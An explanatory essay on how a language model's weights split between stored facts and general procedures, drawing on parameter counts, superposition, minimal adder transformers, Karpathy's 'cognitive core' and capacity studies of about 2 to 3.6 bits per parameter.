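# How much of a language model is lookup table and how much is algorithm

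## Storing and computing in a language model's weights

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words. Almost everything the model does depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts a little at a time to improve the predictions. Programmers write the short code that multiplies and adds the weights, but not the weights themselves.

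Training leaves at least two kinds of thing in a language model's weights. A model can name the sport LeBron James plays, which looks like an entry in a table because the model could not have worked it out from anything else it learned. It can also add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text, which looks like the result of a procedure. How the weights divide between tables and procedures is an open question. It matters most to interpretability researchers, who try to explain how models produce their outputs, because a million unrelated entries need a very different explanation from one short method.

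### Where the parameters sit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer begins with an embedding table, which holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer, which processes each position separately through a wide layer of neurons. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every token that might come next.

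Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because anyone can download its weights. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens and each token's vector has 16,384 numbers, so the embedding table has 2,101,346,304 parameters. *A Full Description of an LLM*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also gives 570,425,344 parameters for the attention layer in each of the 126 blocks, and a width of 53,248 neurons for each MLP layer. According to the formula in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026), an MLP layer of this type consists of three matrices, each measuring the token vector's length by the layer's width, which gives about 2.6 billion parameters per layer. The table below compares the totals with those of an open model of a newer design, taken from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

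| Part | Llama 3.1 405B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and unembedding | 4.2 billion (1%) | 1.16 billion (1%) |
| Attention layers | 71.9 billion (18%) | 0.96 billion (1%) |
| MLP layers | 329.8 billion (81%) | 114.71 billion (98%) |
| Total | 405.8 billion | 116.83 billion |

MLP layers hold most of gpt-oss-120b's parameters because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each block has 128 separate MLPs, called "experts", and a small router picks four of them for each token, so the model uses only about 5 billion parameters per token. In older designs, MLP layers hold a smaller share of the parameters. A block in GPT-2 or Llama 2 has roughly 4D² attention parameters and 8D² MLP parameters, where D is the length of the token vector, so about two thirds of its parameters are in the MLP (*On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization*, 2025). In very small models,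 most parameters are in the embedding and unembedding matrices, which hold vectors for each token in the vocabulary. Pythia-14M, the smallest of a family of research models, has 14,067,712 parameters, of which only 1,189,888 are outside these matrices, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026).

Most of a large model's weights are in its MLP layers, though the exact share depends on the design. This share indicates how much capacity the layers have, but not what they contain.

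### The residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of transformers that most interpretability researchers now use. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers copy information from the stream at one position into the stream at another, which is how the stream at "James" can come to contain the information that "LeBron" came before it.

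Elhage and colleagues also considered a model with all its layers removed. It multiplies the embedding by the unembedding and predicts the next token from the present one alone. At best, it approximates a table of word pairs, in which "Obama" scores highly after "Barack". This is about as close to a pure lookup table as a language model gets, but even here the weights have to hold a compressed approximation of the table. Llama's vocabulary would give 16.4 billion pairs to score, and the two matrices have 4.2 billion parameters between them.

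### Superposition

A different kind of compression happens inside the layers. Llama's 126 MLP layers have 6.7 million neurons, all of which read from and write to a stream of only 16,384 dimensions. If a model used each dimension to represent a single feature (a property of the input), it would run out of dimensions very early.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks, including one that was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. It computed h = Wx, where x lists the five features and h has two numbers, and then y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with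 the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

This packing of more features than there are neurons or dimensions is called superposition, and it can cause errors when several features are active at once. Neighbouring arms of a regular pentagon are 72° apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbours have a value of 0.31 and the two far arms have a value of −0.81. ReLU removes the negative values, and a suitable bias b removes the 0.31s, so the network recovers the right feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are active at once, each has a value of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a value of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, and the network outputs the wrong feature. Superposition is useful only if such collisions are rare. It works much better in high dimensions, where the number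 of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a follow-up to the toy model, states that a network's features can all be perpendicular if there are no more of them than the network has dimensions. Beyond that number, some must overlap. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much of their toy model carries over to real networks. If much of it does, a single weight may serve many features, so nobody can label each weight as part of either a stored fact or a procedure.

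### Tables and algorithms

A lookup table stores a mapping entry by entry, so its description grows with the number of entries. An algorithm is a procedure that works even on unseen cases, and its description is much shorter than the list of cases it handles.

One cannot tell a lookup table from an algorithm by watching what a system does, because any function on finitely many inputs can be written as a table that lists each input with its output. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind made this point in a series of posts on how language models recall facts. A neuron that outputs 3 on "LeBron James" and 1 on "Aaron Judge" can be described exactly as 3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge, and so on through the list of athletes. That description is a lookup table, and a network's output is a sum of such tables. A network that has learned something general can also be described this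 way, as long as the list of inputs is finite. The same is true of a neuron that detects vertical edges in photographs, but that neuron has a better description, "detects vertical edges", which is much shorter than a list of its responses to every picture.

A language model's vocabulary and prompt length are both finite, so in principle a table could also list its response to every possible prompt. But Llama has about 10^5,108 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so no such table could physically exist. This suggests distinguishing a table from an algorithm by the length of the description.

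A second test is whether the model succeeds on unseen inputs. Google DeepMind's team define a pure memorisation task as one where earlier examples do not help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers does not help in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. The two tests usually agree, because a short description cannot hold millions of arbitrary entries. If it gets millions of cases right, it must use some regularity, which will normally extend to cases outside the training data. When the set of inputs is small, however, a network may have trained on all of them. No unseen inputs then remain for testing, and we can judge what the network has learned only by the length of the description.

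### Ten-digit addition

A network could easily store all 100 × 100 = 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For two ten-digit numbers, there are about 10^20 sums, roughly 250 million times the number of parameters in Llama 3.1 405B, so a model that reliably adds ten-digit numbers isn't looking up the answers in a full table.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest, AdderBoard, to find the smallest transformer that can add numbers. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, and its surrounding code may not do any of the adding. The contest grew out of an experiment in which two AI coding agents produced transformers with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, and smaller ones soon followed.

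The smallest entry so far has five parameters. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI agent designed it in one eight-minute run, for about a dollar, by working out suitable weights rather than by training. The model answered all 10,010 test sums correctly. Papailiopoulos divides addition into three jobs: lining up the matching digits, adding each pair, and passing the carry along. The five-parameter model has one attention layer with two heads (units that each move information separately), which use a position signal that repeats every eleven tokens. If a ten-digit number and the symbol after it fill eleven positions, the signal has the same value at matching digits, so the heads can find them. The model uses a single number both to represent the input digits and to score the candidate outputs.

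The model never stores the carry. It works out the carry from its own earlier output, because each digit it writes becomes part of the input for the next step. This is enough when the model writes the digits from the units upward. The sum of a column's two digits, minus the digit written beneath them, is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry and 0 or −1 if it did not. One soft switch with its threshold between 0 and 9 can tell these cases apart, and the model has one such switch.

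Training a model to do a task takes more parameters than designing its weights by hand. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev and Claude (2026; Claude is Anthropic's AI model) trained a 57-parameter transformer from random weights to a perfect score on addition, making it the smallest trained adder known at the time. Its residual stream has five dimensions, two that encode a token's digit and three that encode its position. Three parameters place all ten digits at even intervals along an arc of a circle, replacing a table of twenty separate numbers. An MLP layer with two neurons detects carries, and the model fails if that layer has only one.

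In the typical run, the model spent about 20,000 steps learning something like a digit-by-digit lookup table, which got 50 to 70% of individual digits right but almost no complete sums. Then, within a few thousand steps, accuracy on complete sums rose from near zero to above 90% as the carry mechanism formed. The model's size and shape did not change, so its parameter count alone could not show whether it was using a table or an algorithm.

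These tiny counts depend on what one counts as a parameter. When Ganesan's agents tried to improve on five, they "reached" one parameter by moving four weights into the program code as constants, but a stricter count included them again. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, a blog post about a hand-built adder, gives 95 parameters for its model if one counts every non-zero weight and 36 if one ignores identity matrices, with still lower figures under looser conventions and changes to the design. Its model also uses a quite different algorithm, which keeps the whole remaining total in one number and repeatedly subtracts the largest digit that fits. A fair description of any of these adders would have to include the code that defines its architecture.

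But the disagreement is over only tens of parameters or a page of code, while the table has 10^20 entries. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a related contest that limits each entry to a one-megabyte file and tests it on 10,000 random sums. A megabyte can hold only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so an entry that passes has to contain a procedure. The contest doesn't show whether language models trained on ordinary text add by any method this clean.

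### Birthdays and plurals

Birthdays are the opposite case, because no procedure turns a name into a date. A century has about 36,500 days, so a date of birth within one takes roughly 15 bits to specify, and a million people's dates take about 15 million bits, or a little under two megabytes. Another million people would take the same amount again. Births are slightly more common in some seasons than in others, but this saves only a small fraction of a bit per person, and no further saving can be expected. A model that can reproduce a million birthdays has therefore stored a million associations, which are specific links from an input to an output that cannot be worked out from other knowledge.

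Most of what a model learns from text probably falls between a lookup table and an algorithm. Google DeepMind gives the example of English plurals. Adding "s" usually works, but exceptions such as "child" have to be listed. Other plurals follow narrow rules, which cover a limited group of inputs. A final "y" after a consonant becomes "ies", as in "cities". Words built on "man", such as "fireman", take "men", though "human" and "German" do not. The shortest full description of English plurals therefore combines one broad rule, several narrow ones and a list of exceptions.

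Recalling facts about people can also combine lookup with rules. The team studied athletes' sports because recalling them seemed close to pure memorisation, but found that the last part of a name gave some evidence of the sport. Facts may also predict one another. A person's birthplace is good evidence of their first language, so storing the two together takes less space than storing each separately. It would therefore be a mistake to classify each of a model's abilities as either table or rule and count them, because one ability can be part table and part rule.

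### Three meanings of "share"

What would it mean to say that some percentage of a model is lookup table? There are at least three things one might measure.

There are three ways to measure how much of a language model is lookup table. The first is by information, meaning how many of the bits that training has put into the weights specify individual associations. The second is by location, meaning which layers, neurons or weights hold the associations and what fraction of the network they make up. Researchers often read MLP layers as memories that match keys to values, but these layers can also compute, as the trained adder's MLP layer does when it detects carries. The MLP fraction, 81% for Llama and 98% for gpt-oss-120b, therefore can't be assumed to be the fraction that holds associations. The third is by loss of ability, meaning what the model can no longer do after some of its weights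 are deleted.

These measures need not agree, and can differ widely. Suppose a model has 40 million weights, of which 30 million are embeddings, ten million hold a table of a million birthdays, and 57 do ten-digit addition. Birthdays make up well over 99.9% of the information about birthdays and sums, but the table takes up only a quarter of the model. On a test with equal marks for birthdays and addition, the model would lose half the marks if either the table or the 57 addition weights were deleted. Deleting 57 weights from the table would erase a handful of dates at most.

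So the same model is more than 99.9% lookup, or 25%, or 50%, depending on the measure. The example is also easier to measure than a real model, because the dates and the adder have separate weights. In a model with superposition, the same weights could serve both, and the measure by place would have no clean boundary to use.

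## Three answers to how much is storage

Nobody has measured how a real model's weights divide between stored associations and general procedures, but several people have published predictions or results that favor one answer. One answer is that the weights are mostly storage around a small general core. Another is that a model's abilities run along a continuum from reciting text to reasoning, so dividing them into two groups misdescribes the model. A third possibility is that the same weights store and compute at once, in which case they can't be divided between the two jobs.

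### A small core surrounded by memory

The best-known advocate of the small core is Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from the internet, does "two things that are unrelated": the model picks up knowledge, and it forms small circuits and algorithms, such as those that let it continue a pattern it has seen only in the prompt. Karpathy wants to remove most of the knowledge and keep the algorithms, and he calls what would be left the "cognitive core".

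Karpathy's main evidence is how well models memorise. A model can recite a hash, a scrambled string of characters with no pattern to learn, after training on it once or twice. No person could do that after a single reading. Karpathy thinks people benefit from their bad memories because they have to look for general patterns. He suspects that models rely on what they remember, and that this is why AI agents do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet.

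He also argues that models are so large because developers are "asking them to memorize the internet", as he wrote in a 2024 post that Simon Willison quoted on his blog. He told Patel that a random document from a pre-training dataset is usually junk, such as a run of stock tickers, and that only a very big model can compress so much of it. "Most of that compression is memory work instead of cognitive work," he said, without giving a more precise share.

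Karpathy proposed a core of a few billion parameters in a June 2025 post, which Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* summarised. In October he told Patel that a billion might be enough. He imagined that in 20 years such a model would think well, know what it doesn't know, and look up facts when it needs them. Patel thought a billion was too many. He pointed out that gpt-oss-20b already outperforms the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion parameters, and asked why the core shouldn't shrink to tens of millions. Karpathy allowed that it might get "a little bit smaller". But he said a model needs some basic knowledge because it can't think properly if it has to look everything up, which means even his core would contain a small table.

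He still held this view in March 2026, when he appeared on the podcast No Priors. In the transcript, Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents AutoResearch and the Loopy Era of AI*, he expected much smaller models that keep the cognitive core and specialise in particular tasks, though he said he had not seen much of this yet. He said researchers were still learning how to change a model's weights without damaging its other abilities.

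Karpathy's figure of a billion parameters for the core is a forecast about a new model, trained on much cleaner data and probably distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger model's outputs. He puts today's leading models at about a trillion parameters, but we can't conclude that the core is 0.1% of such a model and the rest is memory, because a small model may do the same task by a different method. Similarly, a 57-parameter transformer can add ten-digit numbers, but we can't infer from this how many parameters Llama uses for addition.

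### Li's three shares

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the small-core idea a more formal basis. He writes a model's parameter count as a sum:

N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling

N_fact is the share devoted to specific facts, such as dates and names. N_proc is the share devoted to skills, such as reasoning and following instructions. N_ling is the share devoted to grammar, vocabulary and style.

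Li argues that better training can shrink the last two but not the first. Developers have repeatedly matched an old model's reasoning scores with a much smaller new one. He cites an estimate, known as the Densing Law, that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. But Li counts a fact as an association, like a birthday, and better reasoning doesn't reduce the bits needed to specify one. Picking out a university's founding year from the last 500 years or so takes about nine bits. Li supports the argument with a test of obscure facts, on which newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

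If Li is right, the factual share of a model should rise as training methods improve, provided the model keeps its knowledge. Take a 70-billion-parameter model that uses half its parameters for facts. If developers make everything else ten times more compact, the model needs 38.5 billion parameters and facts take up 91% of them. If facts took up only a tenth of the original model, the same improvement would bring their share to 53%. Li's equation fits both cases because he defines three shares but gives no sizes for them.

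Adding the terms also assumes that each parameter, or at least each fraction of one, has a single job, which is in dispute. Li's argument about bits gives the smallest number of parameters that could hold a set of facts. It doesn't show which parameters hold them, or whether those parameters do other things as well.

### A continuum from recitation to reasoning

Goodfire, an interpretability company, quotes Karpathy's cognitive core as a hypothesis worth testing. Its paper *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes an experiment that removed the parts of a model's weights on which few training examples seemed to depend. The model could then recite far less memorised text, but its logical reasoning survived, and its other abilities suffered to varying degrees. Goodfire concludes that abilities lie on a "spectrum" rather than dividing neatly in two, and that those in the middle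 "blend memory and computation in different proportions".

Factual recall is one of the abilities that fall between memorised text and reasoning. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France has stored more than a particular string of words, since it can use the fact in sentences that weren't in its training data, but the fact is still about one city and one country. Goodfire found that factual recall behaves more like memorised text than like reasoning.

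Arithmetic is a more surprising case, because addition has a short general procedure. Goodfire suggests that a model uses some of the same parts to work out 30 + 60 as it does to recite text. In one school maths problem, the edited model reasoned correctly up to the last step and then got the sum wrong. Goodfire compares this with people's use of memorised multiplication tables in mental arithmetic. It also cites earlier work that found components in language models for adding particular ranges of numbers. Such a component is a narrow rule, so calling it either a table entry or an algorithm would be misleading.

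A spectrum of test scores is not enough to show that the two-way split is wrong, however. Suppose a model keeps birthdays in a pure table and adds with a pure algorithm. An exam with equal numbers of birthday questions and sums would fall in the middle of Goodfire's spectrum, although nothing inside the model is intermediate. School maths problems are a bit like this exam, since they need both reasoning and calculation. Researchers have to find individual mechanisms of intermediate breadth that together make up a good part of the model. English plurals show that language has plenty of regularities of this size to learn, but not how a model stores them.

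Goodfire's position is also closer to Karpathy's than the word "spectrum" suggests. The company says it can separate the directions in weight space that mainly support memorisation from those that mainly support general computation. That claim is compatible with most abilities drawing on both.

### The same weights doing both jobs

The strongest published evidence for shared weights comes from models that learned wrong answers. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition after replacing 5% of the training answers with random numbers. Each false answer differed from the true one in every digit, so a model could learn it only by memorising it. The models memorised nearly all the false answers and still added unseen pairs of numbers almost perfectly.

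Such a model seems to do the addition even on problems it has memorised. Du and colleagues took the residual stream after each layer and converted it directly into a predicted first digit. At layer 2, this gave the correct digit on about half of the memorised problems and the false one on about 10%. By layer 3, it gave the false digit nearly every time.

The change happens in neurons that already take part in addition. One neuron is strongly active when a sum is between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The model memorised the false equation 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct answer is 7564). Memorisation reduced the neuron's activation on this problem from 2.07 to 0.18, but its response to other sums stayed broadly the same. The neuron now serves both a narrow rule about ranges and a stored exception to it, so it can't sensibly be counted as only one of them. Du and colleagues call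 the exceptions "outlier heuristics", building on earlier research that described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics".

They found something similar with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Again, the model had memorised some false answers. It could have stored these without identifying Adam's mentor, but removing information about the mentor from the residual stream made the memorised answers much less likely. The components that produced correct answers also appeared to be a subset of those that produced memorised ones. According to Du and colleagues, a 2024 study by Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts similarly found that verbatim recitation in large language models builds on general language abilities.

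If a model stores facts with the same machinery it uses to compute, no percentage of its weights can belong to storage alone. Du and colleagues do not go this far, and their experiments leave room for doubt. A false sum is an unusual association because the model can start from the correct answer and alter it, which it cannot do with a birthday. In the questions about mentors, the researchers call two successive lookups reasoning, first for Adam's mentor and then for that person's crush.

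The dependence they found also runs mainly in one direction, with the memorised false answers relying on the adding machinery. When they replaced the neurons' activations with those from before memorisation, the false answers largely went away, and accuracy on unseen sums was 100%. Karpathy could accept these results and still hope to extract his core.

The core would be threatened if the dependence ran the other way and reasoning relied on stored facts. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, thinks this is likely. People learn techniques from concrete examples and only later apply them more widely. If models do the same, removing the examples might also remove the technique. Goedecke adds that good reasoning may need broad concepts that only large models have room for. He cites an Anthropic finding that a question about dogs activates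 only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, but also patterns for "animal" and "pet" in a large one.

Goedecke offers these as reasons for suspicion but has no experiment that tests them. Karpathy has already conceded that the core needs some knowledge, so they disagree about how much. The core could still be small if it needed a schoolchild's general knowledge, but it would hardly count as a core if it needed most of the knowledge in a leading model.

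### Findings that would count against each view

The disagreement comes down to five empirical questions. For each question, the table lists a result that would count against each view.

| Question | Against a small core | Against a continuum | Against shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How full is the storage? | Associations need only a small part of the model's capacity | Nearly all the stored information is single entries, with little in narrow rules | Facts and skills use up capacity independently, with no saving from shared parts |
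| Do facts have a place? | Facts are spread through the weights that general skills depend on | Weights fall into two clear groups, one for single facts and one for general skills | Each fact sits in a few weights that do nothing else |
| Can facts be removed alone? | Reasoning gets worse in step with the number of facts removed | Every mechanism is either lost with the facts or untouched | Researchers can delete facts in bulk from the weights without harming any skill |
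| Are skills general procedures? | Most skills are huge collections of narrow rules | Most skills are short procedures that work on all unseen cases | Skills run on compact circuits that play no part in recall |
| Can the two be built apart? | A small model reasons poorly even when it can look up any fact | A small general core and a plain table of facts together match an ordinary model | A model with a separate memory stores new facts without changing the weights it reasons with, and loses no ability |

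The amount a model stores is much better evidence about the small core than about sharing, because a model could be full to capacity and still use every weight for several jobs. If researchers delete a million facts and the model can still reason, its reasoning did not need those facts. A loss of reasoning would be less informative, because it might mean that reasoning depends on the facts or only that the deletion method was clumsy.

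Building reasoning and memory separately is the most direct test of whether the model Karpathy wants is possible. It is a weaker test of existing models, because engineers might succeed in giving a small reasoning model a separate memory even if ordinary training always mixes the two.

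## How much factual information the parameters can hold

A model's capacity is the largest amount of information about its training data that it can store, measured in bits. Capacity is hard to measure on ordinary text because nobody knows how many bits of fact the text contains. Two groups of researchers instead trained models on made-up data whose information content they could calculate exactly, and added more until the models could store no more. One group measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter and the other about 3.6.

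### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated short biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun at random. The 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields, 263 employers and two pronouns give about 2.1 × 10^14 combinations, so specifying one person's details takes about 47.6 bits. The program also drew names from 160 million possibilities, which adds about 7 bits per person if it used a million names.

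A model may know some of these details only partly, so Allen-Zhu and Li gave partial credit. They used the model's loss, which is −ln of the probability it gives to the right answer. For N people, the number of bits learned is

N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)

N₀ is the number of possible names, S₀ is the number of possible combinations of details, and p₁ and p₂ are the average losses on a person's name and details. A model that guesses the details at random has p₂ = ln S₀, which makes the second term zero. A model that gives the right details a probability of 1 has p₂ = 0 and gets the full 47.6 bits per person. If the probability is one half, the model gets one bit less. Stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance" add nothing to the total, because the formula counts only the loss on names and details.

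Allen-Zhu and Li proved a closely related lower bound on the number of bits a model's weights need to reach given losses. The proof averages over many random datasets, because a programmer could write any single dataset into the architecture and need no parameters. Ganesan's agents used the same loophole to build a nominally one-parameter adder.

The models were variants of GPT-2 with between a million and half a billion parameters, and each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. The models that stored the most held between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. When the facts in the training data amounted to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of them. Depth and width made little difference, and neither did the number or length of the attributes in a second, more abstract dataset.

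With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large body of text may give the capital of the United States thousands of exposures and an obscure birthday only one. Karpathy's remark that a model can recite a hash after one or two readings need not conflict with this, because learning one string in a large model with unused capacity is easier than filling a model to its limit.

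Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the models could use their stored facts by fine-tuning them on questions about half of the people and then asking about the other half. The models could answer from most of what they had stored, though those right at the limit lost about a sixth of their accuracy. Varied wording in the training text mattered more. When each person had one unvarying biography, the models stored almost as many bits, but Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that models trained this way could answer almost no questions about the people described. A bit count can therefore include facts that a model can only reproduce in their original sentence.

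Models with no MLP layers also stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so their attention layers must be storing facts, although these models are smaller and hold fewer facts in total. After 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers reduced capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5. In a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer, capacity per parameter fell by a factor of only 1.3, although the model used just 8.8% of its parameters on each token. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 after training left capacity almost unchanged, so an 8-bit weight can hold 2 bits of factual information. Rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

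Ordinary training data is much less clean. To imitate it, Allen-Zhu and Li drew seven eighths of the training text from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the same person rarely appeared twice. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model had stored about a twentieth as much useful information as it did without this junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less than a model trained on clean data with 100 exposures. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did not reduce the amount stored, and marking the useful biographies with a special token cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

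This result complicates Karpathy's argument that models are large because they have to memorise the internet's junk. In the experiment, the model learned almost nothing about the people in the junk data, so their biographies can't have filled its weights. The biographies harmed the model by slowing its learning of everything else.

### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on increasingly large sets of random strings instead of text. Each string had 64 tokens, picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704, and no pattern makes it easier to predict. The models memorised small sets completely, but once the sets passed a certain size, the number of bits the models held stopped rising.

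To count these bits, Morris and colleagues defined "unintended memorization", the information a model holds about its particular training data beyond what it knows about the process that produced the data:

mem(x) = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

x is a piece of training data, θ̂ is the trained model, and θ is a reference model that represents the general process. H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x, given what follows the bar. The formula gives the number of bits the trained model saves when the reference model is already available. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2^100 and states the 31-digit answer. A reference model that can do arithmetic already predicts the answer, so the text counts as barely memorised even if the trained model reproduces it perfectly.

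No program can find the shortest description of every text, so the researchers estimated its length from the probabilities that the models assign. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, can store a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability a model gives it. For the second term, they used the higher of the two models' probabilities. A sentence therefore has 10 bits of unintended memorization if the trained model gives it 1,024 times the probability that the reference model does, and none if the reference model gives it the higher probability.

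For random strings, the reference is the uniform distribution, so everything a model saves relative to it is memorisation. The table lists some of the models that Morris and colleagues measured, with 32-bit and 16-bit weights.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Capacity in bits (32-bit weights) | Bits per parameter (32-bit) | Bits per parameter (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 80,400 | 339,000 | 4.23 | 3.93 |
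| 1 | 256 | 1.33 million | 4.15 million | 3.12 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 128 | 667,000 | 2.66 million | 3.99 | 3.89 |
| 4 | 256 | 3.70 million | 13.6 million | 3.68 | 3.51 |
| 8 | 32 | 169,000 | 512,000 | 3.02 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 256 | 6.86 million | 27.1 million | 3.96 | 3.65 |
| Mean of all 16 models | | | | 3.83 | 3.51 |

The usual figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from a line fitted through the results for models with 16-bit weights. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the mean capacity per parameter by only 9%, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. Morris and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

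Two differences may explain why random strings gave 3.6 bits per parameter and Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies gave 2. The biographies are written in sentences, and the 2 bits exclude whatever the model stores about their wording. The random strings also had far more exposures. The largest model in the table reaches capacity at about 36,000 strings, and a million training steps of 2,048 strings each would show it every string more than 50,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that longer training would raise their figure, but they used far fewer exposures. Neither group trained on the other's kind of data, so the cause remains uncertain. For facts in sentences, 2 bits per parameter is probably the better estimate.

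### From bits to facts

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token. An arbitrary token from Llama's vocabulary takes 17 bits to store, so the model could store at most 1.7 billion of them. That is about one in 9,000 of its training tokens, so the model can't be a copy of its training data.

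Facts take much less space than the text around them. A founding year takes about 9 bits, so the 8-billion-parameter model could hold 3.2 billion of them at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 1.8 billion at 2 bits, ignoring the space needed to specify which institution each year belongs to. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold the details of about 336 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's imaginary people, or half as many if each fact had appeared only 100 times in training.

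It is much less clear how many bits of fact there are to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, which they put at 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all of it. This is a guess, and it works out to less than 0.7 bits per word. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters. The two estimates cover different collections, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the total is.

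Capacity is also only an upper limit on how much a model stores. Two models of the same size and design have the same capacity even if one stores birthdays and the other only does arithmetic. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the trained adder with 57 parameters could hold about 200 bits, but it needs no table of sums. Finding what share of a model's capacity goes to facts would require counting the facts it holds, and the result would be a share of information rather than of weights.

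### Memorisation of ordinary text

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages, after removing all duplicates. On small datasets, the models memorised more as the researchers added text. Just before the dataset held more information than the models could store, their predictions on new text got worse. Past that point, unintended memorisation fell and the predictions improved, a pattern known as double descent. One explanation the researchers find plausible is that a model with no room left for separate passages has to save space by storing what they have in common.

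Other tests also suggest that a typical passage leaves little trace in a model trained on a lot of text. Models trained on a very small set of passages could complete every one from its first 32 tokens. When the training set was large, they completed training passages no more often than new ones, so general knowledge of language could account for every success. Morris and colleagues then tried to tell from a model's loss whether a passage had been in its training data. They derived a formula for how well this method works and tested it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicts that for current models, which train on 100 or more tokens per parameter, the method does no better than chance on an average passage.

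In these experiments, the reference was a model trained on far more text. If the reference also stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France, that fact counts as generalisation in the smaller model, although it is still an association. The decline in unintended memorization is a decline in knowledge of particular passages, and the number of facts about the world that a model stores could keep rising at the same time. The decline therefore does not show that large models replace facts with algorithms.

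### Rules and exceptions in one network

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, devised a problem that requires a network to memorise and generalise at the same time. Each input x is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Most labels follow a fixed rule, y = sign(w⋆ · x), where w⋆ is a list of weights hidden from the network. The remaining fraction ε of labels are random, with +1 and −1 equally likely. The network isn't told which labels are random, but it has to memorise them and also apply the rule to new inputs.

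A linear model, which has one weight for each number in the input, can't be good at both recalling random labels and learning the rule behind the other labels. Farné and colleagues varied its regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small. In their main example, a tenth of the labels were random, and there were about 2.2 times as many training inputs as numbers in each input. Weak regularisation helped the model recall the random labels, stronger regularisation helped it learn the rule, and no setting gave a low error on both.

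Wider models can do much better. The researchers analysed models that first pass the input through a layer of fixed nonlinear features, in the limit where this layer is infinitely wide. For these models, the trade-off depends on the ratio of two numbers. The first, μ₁, measures the linear part of the features, which the model uses to learn the rule. The second, μ⋆, measures the nonlinear part, which can absorb the exceptions. If training minimises squared error, the best ratio is

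μ₁ / μ⋆ = (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)^(−1/2)

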